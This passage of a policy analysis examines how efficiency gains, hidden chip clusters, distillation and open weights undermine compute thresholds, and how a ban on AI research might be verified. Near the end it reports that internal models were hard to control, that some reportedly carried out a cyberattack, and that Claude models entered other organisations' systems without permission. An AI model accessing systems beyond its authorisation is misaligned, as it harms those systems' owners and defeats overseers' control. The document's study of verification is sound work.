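Prices for using models provide a rough check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 per cent range of 1.54 to 6.75. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating such figures as confirmation of similar training estimates. It argues that prices fell mostly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and that similar rates can result from quite different processes.

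For planning, a yearly gain of 3× is a cautious assumption and 10× is a central one. Neither is a measured constant, and the evidence does not rule out 2× or 50×.

### How long a small cluster stays too small

Let C be the computation that a capability needs today, H the computation a hidden cluster can supply in a year, and r the yearly gain in efficiency. After t years the capability needs only C divided by r to the power t. It fits inside the cluster when

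C / rᵗ = H

Solving for t gives

t = ln(C/H) / ln(r)

Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered, supply about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of full speed. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today requires 500 times as much. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a year's training on those chips would be enough after about 5.7 years for r = 3, or 2.7 years for r = 10.

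| Hidden H100s | FLOP in a year | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 9.0 years | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6.3 years | 4.0 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.0 years | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | now | now | now | now |

Ten thousand hidden H100s can supply the full 10^26 FLOP in a year with today's training methods, and ten thousand is the low end of Scher's guess at how many chips would escape monitoring. In the early years of an agreement, hidden chips would therefore be a bigger problem than more efficient training methods. Efficiency becomes the main problem only if monitors find nearly all the large clusters.

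Scher's prediction about a DeepSeek model suggests that the small-cluster problem may be close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected that a year later somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly a year's output from 16 H100s.

### Varying the assumptions

The table assumes a year-long run, so the model would be finished a year after the times shown. A violator could start earlier and run for longer, or wait for better methods and run for less time. A run of 1/ln(r) years finishes earliest, which is about eleven months if r is 3 and five months if r is 10. In either case, it finishes less than three months sooner than a year-long run. Epoch AI similarly finds that runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice for developers.

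Cheaper chips shorten the wait if the violator has a fixed budget, but not if the limit is a fixed amount of computing capacity, as MIRI's is. A budget that buys 16 H100s' worth of computing today would buy 1.5 times as much next year, which would cut the wait from 5.7 years to 4.1 if r is 3, or from 2.7 to 2.3 if r is 10.

Nobody knows C for a dangerous ability that no model yet has. The wait depends on the logarithm of C, so even a large error in C has a limited effect on it. If a government estimates 10^26 FLOP and the ability actually needs 10^28, the wait is 4.2 years longer at the slower rate and two years longer at the faster one.

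The most doubtful assumption is that r is the same for large and small runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by training small models with newer and older techniques. Most individual improvements saved less than half the computation. The switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced computation by about 8× at a low standard of performance and 29× at a higher one. When the researchers extended these trends to 2023 computing budgets, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1× a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might have been only 20-fold.

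This finding suggests that methods have helped big developers more than small ones. It offers limited reassurance about 16 H100s, because a cluster that size counts as large by the scale of Gundlach and colleagues. Its yearly output is about fifteen times the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP they take as a typical 2023 budget. The finding also calls for caution because, as Epoch AI points out, it extrapolates a long way from experiments that stopped at about 10^18 FLOP.

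A ban might itself lower r. If the best improvements show their value only in large runs, developers barred from such runs will find fewer of them. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, doubts that the effect would be dramatic. Of 36 innovations behind two recent models, half could have been developed on no more than eight H100s. But that half may not account for half of the gain, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the improvement to two changes. If a ban cut r from 3 to 2, the 16-H100 cluster would still reach the capability, but it would take nine years instead of 5.7, which is a useful delay.

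Efficiency also varies widely between models released at the same time. Mertens and colleagues compared major developers' models, controlling for company and release date, and found that those near the top of the range used computation 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. If efficiency improves 3× a year, that gap equals more than three years of progress. A threshold that is safe for a typical developer may therefore be too high for an unusually skilled one.

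### Old abilities for more people, new ones for the richest

Efficiency gains help small and large developers in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects, adapting an idea that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) had applied to training data. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance, so the largest spenders reach new levels first.

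In their model, money buys operations and operations buy performance:

performance = f(g(investment))

Better chips improve the function g, and better methods improve f. When either improves, every developer gets more performance for the same spending. A small developer can then reach last year's best performance, but the leader will have improved too, unless performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99 per cent accurate for two decades, so the leader has almost no room to stay ahead of an efficient newcomer.

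The performance effect is the main threat to a rule against building models better than today's best. A developer that keeps its training runs just under 10^26 FLOP could comply with the threshold and still pass today's frontier within two years, without hiding anything. If r is 3, a run of that size in two years will match a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP using today's methods. If r is 10, it will match a run of 10^28 FLOP, about twenty times the size of the Grok 4 run.

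A compute threshold would still slow progress at the frontier considerably. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies annual gains of 1.5× from chips, 2.5× from investment and 3× from methods to get about 11× a year. A cap on the size of training runs would leave only the gains from methods. On a logarithmic scale, that would remove a little more than half of the growth, or a little less than half if methods improve at 6× a year, the paper's higher figure. Mertens and colleagues attribute an even larger share, 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, to computation. However, their data stop in March 2025 and miss much of the later progress from reinforcement learning.

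The access effect matters more for a ban on a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Whether such a ban works depends on how many people can reach that level and whether anyone can watch them all, even if the leaders have something better. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power reaches that level 4.2 years after the leader if r is 3, and two years after if r is 10.

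Pilz and colleagues see this interval as a chance to prepare. Large developers will probably meet a dangerous ability first, so oversight of a few companies can give governments warning, and the companies' stronger models may help to build defences. This approach works better for software flaws, which people can repair, than for biology, where attackers may have the advantage. It also depends on the leading developer noticing the ability, telling the government and keeping the model secure.

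The two aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions, so a fixed threshold serves both less well over time. A regulator who wants to cover only the few largest runs would have to raise it about 5× a year, while one who wants to block a fixed ability would have to lower it by a factor of r a year. Starting from 10^26, the threshold after two years would be 2.5 × 10^27 for the first aim and, for the second, about 10^25 if r is 3 or 10^24 if r is 10.

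### Copies, open models and longer thinking

A violator can often use a stronger model that somebody else has trained, but the crossing-time formula assumes that each violator trains a model alone.

Distillation, which trains one model to copy another, takes the least computation of any way to match an existing model's ability. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability and needed only 3 per cent of its training computation, according to Epoch AI. If that ratio held for a frontier model, copying a 10^26 FLOP model would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly 900 H100s running for 100 days. Today's much larger models may need a larger share. But a threshold that counts only the final run would miss the computation used to train the larger model, and a regulator can't sensibly count that computation against a company that merely copied a public model.

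The gains can also spread through data, because anyone who obtains a good dataset benefits from it without repeating the research behind it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments and found that the better data saved more computation than the better designs.

Distillation makes r depend on what the ban forbids. For an ability that existing models have, the fast rates that Scher measured are appropriate, because followers can learn from those models. If a ban works and nobody trains a model beyond the frontier, violators have no stronger model to copy, so the slower rates are a better guide and the 16-H100 cluster is more likely to need five years than two. One successful violation, or one stronger model trained before the agreement, would give later violators a model to copy.

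A developer can also publish a model's parameters (its weights) so that anyone can run it. No training threshold can then restrict access to the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, performed as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. When abilities spread this way, a threshold restricts them for a matter of months, whatever the value of r.

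Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which would barely fit in the fast memory of a cluster small enough to escape registration under MIRI's plan. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to verify that a model has been deleted, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch small clusters that run models as well as large ones that train them. This is Barnett's main reason for wanting to prevent dangerous training.

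Using more computation when a model runs also weakens the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining. Another tenfold gain beyond the usual trend would bring the crossing time forward by 2.1 years if r is 3 and by one year if r is 10. Recent estimates of r already include part of the gain from reasoning, so adding all of it would count some progress twice.

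Longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer, which may give monitors a way to notice it. Barnett points out that if dangerous results need a lot of computation, only large, already monitored clusters could produce them. Scher is less reassured, citing an experiment in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each. A harmful task that needs only one good answer may not need a large cluster.

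### Lowering the threshold

A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve. To keep blocking an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, it would divide the threshold by r every year. The table shows the resulting thresholds and how many H100s could reach each one in 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Years from now | Threshold if r = 3 | H100s | Threshold if r = 10 | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
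| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,700 | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 10^24 | 290 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 10^23 | 29 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 | 10^21 | 1, for a month |

The first reductions in the threshold would affect few people. Even at 10^25 FLOP, a developer needs thousands of chips for months, and the owners of such clusters are mostly large companies that monitors would be watching anyway. Lower thresholds would reach universities and young companies, many of which can raise the money for a smaller cluster. At $30,000 a chip, 120 H100s cost $3.6 million and 29 cost less than $1 million. In the collection that Mertens and colleagues studied, only 122 of the 809 models came from the ten major developers.

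No one knows how many runs a low threshold would cover. Epoch AI projects the number of notable models above various thresholds, but warns that at levels well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projection. Unpublished models would add to that. Suppose that 20 runs a year exceed 10^26 FLOP, that each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number by ten, and that inspectors can examine 200 runs a year. They could check every run if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of them at 10^24 and a hundredth at 10^23. Almost all the added runs would be harmless, and a violation among them would be easier to miss.

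The threshold would also fall below the scale that Baker and colleagues' verification methods are meant for, which is thousands of chips running for months. If the lower end of that range is 1,000 H100s running for 100 days, the threshold would drop below it in about three years with r = 3, or eighteen months with r = 10. In both cases, this would happen before the end of the five years of preparation that Harack and colleagues thought data-centre verification would need.

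An exemption for narrow models, such as weather models, would spare some users. Barnett would permit training runs in narrow, safe fields. Inspectors would then have to check what a model can do or what it is for. This would bring back part of the Biological Weapons Convention's difficulty of verifying purpose.

Negotiators would also have to agree on how fast to lower the threshold. Given Epoch AI's interval of 2× to 50× a year, the right threshold three years from now could be anywhere between about 10^25 and 10^21 FLOP. A country with many small developers would have reason to argue for the low estimate of progress, while a country that fears a rival's secret programme would have reason to argue for the high one. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to exploit such disputes by presenting political objections as engineering requirements. Writing a schedule into the agreement would avoid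 renegotiating the threshold every year, but the schedule could turn out to be badly wrong. Reviewing the threshold against tests of what small training runs can achieve would be more accurate, provided that both sides accepted the tests.

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile at first. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would offset about two years of progress if r is 3 and one year if r is 10, with little burden on ordinary users. A further cut to 10^24 would offset as much again, but it would bring in clusters of about 300 chips and require new inspection methods. Below 10^24, the burden grows quickly and the chance of finding a violator shrinks. Barnett similarly argues that controlling computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Barnett adds that governments would probably also have to restrict the research that raises r to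 restrain AI for more than a few months.

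## Restricting AI research itself: insiders, publications and small experiments

MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research as well as chips, because better methods could otherwise let a violator train a dangerous model on the few chips that escape monitoring. The forbidden work, called "restricted research", includes work that makes general AI models more capable or cheaper to train, and work that would undermine the monitoring, such as better ways to train across many small sites. The restrictions should be as narrow as possible and leave people free to build safe models for particular tasks.

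### A ban without a definition

MIRI's researchers admit that they do not yet have a good, specific definition of restricted research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments verify a ban but leaves open what the ban should cover.

A definition of restricted research would have to deal with awkward cases. The agreement would let companies keep running existing models for customers. An engineer who made a permitted model answer twice as fast would also speed up reinforcement learning, since a model spends much of that training producing answers. The engineer may not have intended this, and two honest inspectors could disagree about whether it was a violation. Gain-of-function rules have the same weakness, because they also depend on what a scientist should have expected.

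Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance. Anyone who then did forbidden work would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding, because either the reviewers had approved the work by mistake or the researcher had evaded the review. But reviewers would have to predict what a project might lead to, which Scher concedes is difficult.

### How small the experiments can be

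MIRI's researchers doubt that a limit on chips would restrict research enough. Their colleague Peter Barnett studied 36 innovations, and they estimate from one of his graphs that about two-thirds were developed with less computing power than 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's agreement would leave unregistered.

The innovations were improvements to pretraining that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how fast the hardware was and how much total computation the experiments used. Some of the best-known improvements needed very little hardware speed or computation.

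| Innovation | Total computation (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| The transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips | negligible | 50 |

One H100 running at 40 per cent of full speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in 28 hours. ZeRO shows why a limit on total computation and a limit on hardware would catch different research. Its inventors needed many chips at once to show that the method worked, but they did not have to train whole models.

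The study has gaps that lead it to underestimate the resources research required. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and the first paper on a method may not test whether it still helps in a large model. The sample leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all improvements to reinforcement learning. Developers also tend to cite their own work, which supplied five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

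On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer, so they might have managed with less hardware. The amount of hardware used for new innovations roughly doubled each year, and if that continued, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A chip limit would slow research more if future discoveries need that much hardware, but the trend may only show that researchers use whatever they have. The study is good evidence that chip limits alone would still allow a lot of research, but it counts innovations without measuring how much each one helped.

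### Watching the researchers

If only a few people could do the work, monitors would find it easier to watch them than to watch small clusters. MIRI's estimates of how many people could do it depend on who is counted. The last column shows how many innocent people a check would flag if it got one in 20 of them wrong.

| Group | Approximate size | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers critical to frontier progress | hundreds, say 500 | 25 |
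| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 | 250 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 3,500 |
| Employees of the relevant hardware companies | 1 million | 50,000 |

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Investigators could look into 25 false alarms properly, but 3,500 would take them years. Scher lists measures including interviews, monitoring software on work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, whose reliability is unproven. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress lawful research.

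Scher guesses that methods would improve at about a third of the present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work. That would triple the time before a dangerous capability could fit on 16 H100s. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the wait would rise from 5.7 years to 17 if efficiency now improves threefold a year, or from 2.7 years to eight if it improves tenfold. These delays are long, but the guess is not based on a model, and other researchers might learn to do the work of those who stopped.

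Job moves could expose a secret project. If a dozen well-known researchers left for an employer nobody had heard of, intelligence agencies would want to know why. This clue would be least useful just after a ban, when thousands of people might change jobs for innocent reasons. Scher informally expects criminal penalties to cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Just after a ban, inspectors would learn more by regularly asking leading researchers what they were working on than by waiting for someone to disappear.

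Publications already describe AI research incompletely, which is why Barnett had to study open models. Some violators might still publish, out of conviction or for credit, and nuclear inspectors routinely search the scientific literature for similar clues. Scher also proposes that officials review sensitive papers before publication. This would stop a dangerous method from spreading but also hide it from outside observers. A researcher's silence would also be weaker evidence of a violation, because researchers who obeyed the ban would publish nothing on the forbidden subjects either.

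### Auditors and approved methods

MIRI's agreement would place auditors inside the companies that had been building frontier models. OpenAI, for example, might become a company that only makes products from existing models, with American and Chinese auditors checking that it did nothing else. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, but those inspectors don't work for a rival government. A Chinese auditor at OpenAI would bring back the problem of inspections that reveal too much.

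Scher proposes having an AI system read the code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system received all the material and that nobody had tricked it. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign attestations, like those that American biologists sign for their grants. Scher expects attestations to be useless against a highly competent violator.

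With a list of approved methods, inspectors would look for the results of forbidden research instead of the research itself. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips would submit the code, and inspectors would check, probably by computer, that it used only methods on the list. The list would start with all the major known methods. If the code used a new method, that would be evidence that someone had broken the ban, or at least a reason to ask where the method came from.

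This would make it harder for a secret project to test its discoveries at scale, since the biggest clusters would be monitored, but the project could still use its own hidden chips. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, and several hidden clusters could do much more. Another gap is that a developer can improve a model by using approved code with a new, better dataset. Scher proposes reviewing training data as well, but the methods for proving which data trained a model are not ready for use.

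### When AI does the research

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work. If the estimate is about right, they also led nearly three-quarters of it, so monitors could still learn a lot by watching them. That may no longer be true by the time governments have negotiated an agreement.

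| Source of evidence | While people lead the research | As AI leads more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | A limited number of people have the skills | Copies of a capable model can do much of their work |
| Job moves | A secret project has to recruit experts | It can recruit fewer |
| Publications | Some researchers want credit | Fewer people have a career reason to publish |
| Embedded auditors | They can question staff and read code | They depend more on automated checks and records of what the AI did |
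| Approved-method lists | New methods show up in large monitored runs | The check still works, but has more new methods to assess |
| Whistleblowers | Many employees understand the work | Fewer may know what the project is doing |

AI can also reduce the expertise needed to use other people's discoveries. In one benchmark, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A small secret team with such a model could use published methods that it would once have needed specialists to reproduce.

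Scher thinks monitors would have one advantage, because recording everything an AI system does raises fewer objections than constantly recording everything a researcher does, which would outrage many people. Automated classifiers could search the system's instructions and output for forbidden research, although users might disguise the work and the classifiers would cover only monitored chips. Once AI can do nearly all the research, a violator with a copy of a capable model needs chips but hardly any experts. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem and suggests that models that could automate AI research be restricted before they spread.

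### What insiders can reveal

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. Insiders can explain the purpose of the work, as the Soviet defectors did, and may know about computers that no inspector has seen. But they can report a violation only if they recognise it, and they are more likely to report it if the law protects them.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a specific and substantial danger connected with a catastrophic risk. The protection also covers reports of violations of SB 53 itself. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role may have to rely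 on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. SB 53 does not limit research or the size of training runs, so a very large run would not in itself violate it.

Rewards might persuade more people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, Scher notes. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would give an employee at most $300,000 for reporting one, which may not make up for a lost career at a frontier company. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more to people in countries where speaking out could lead to prison.

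AI company employees have been unusually willing to talk. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts resigning in protest or going public with their concerns in February. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an insider's claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, and that those models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop training new models.

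These accounts are good evidence of what many employees fear. They are less useful for verification, because they do not give the size of a training run or describe a new method in a way outsiders could check. The sources were also discussing lawful work. After a ban, the people most worried about the research would probably be the first to leave, and those who stayed would fear criminal charges. A government running a secret project could also choose its staff for loyalty.

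A secret project is also more likely to be exposed if more people work on it. Suppose each member has a 3 per cent chance of exposing the project in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 50 members then has a 78 per cent chance of exposure that year. If AI lets five people do the same work, the chance falls to 14 per cent.

### Models that never leave the company

Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a new model, but they learn little from the release about when the company trained the model or whether it has a better one. Mills' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies' staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

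In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one such model, an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Employees used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Outsiders could not have learned about the model from Anthropic's products. An internal model can speed up research and produce training data for its successors even if no customer uses it.

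Internal models sometimes leave public traces. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were responsible for a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A proof shows that someone has a very capable model, and an attack may lead investigators to it, but only after the model has been built. A violator could also keep its discoveries secret, although it might not be able to prevent accidents.

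Safety rules that apply only at release could make public releases a worse signal of what companies have already built. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements might slow releases. Slower releases may protect the public, but they also give a company more time to use a model that outsiders don't know about. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. A regulator that agreed would need access to models during training, because tests of public products would come too late.

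### The audits that six companies have promised

Outside auditors may soon get some of that access. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports.

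The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to apply. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

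| Question | Could the audit answer it? |
|---|---|
| Do the company's safety controls work? | Yes, if the auditor has enough access |
| Does the company have a stronger unreleased model? | The auditor may find out, but the public may not |
| How much computation did a training run use? | Only if the company includes this in the audit |
| Have researchers found a more efficient training method? | Probably not, since this is not a failure of a safety control |
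| Does another organisation have a secret data centre? | No |

The accord's most useful feature is that it covers training as well as deployment, so the auditor's remit should include internal models. The controls must also cover models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor with access to the logs might find cases that a company had missed or chosen not to report.

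But these audits would test whether a company's own controls work, not whether the company is keeping to a limit on research or computation. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The dated commitments do not include publishing the findings or giving them to the government, so a rival country would have little reason to rely on the audits. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

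An earlier outside review shows that such checks are useful but can easily miss the most important model. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated research in a February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned Anthropic's use of a staff survey and objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. But Anthropic's claims covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the review did not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.
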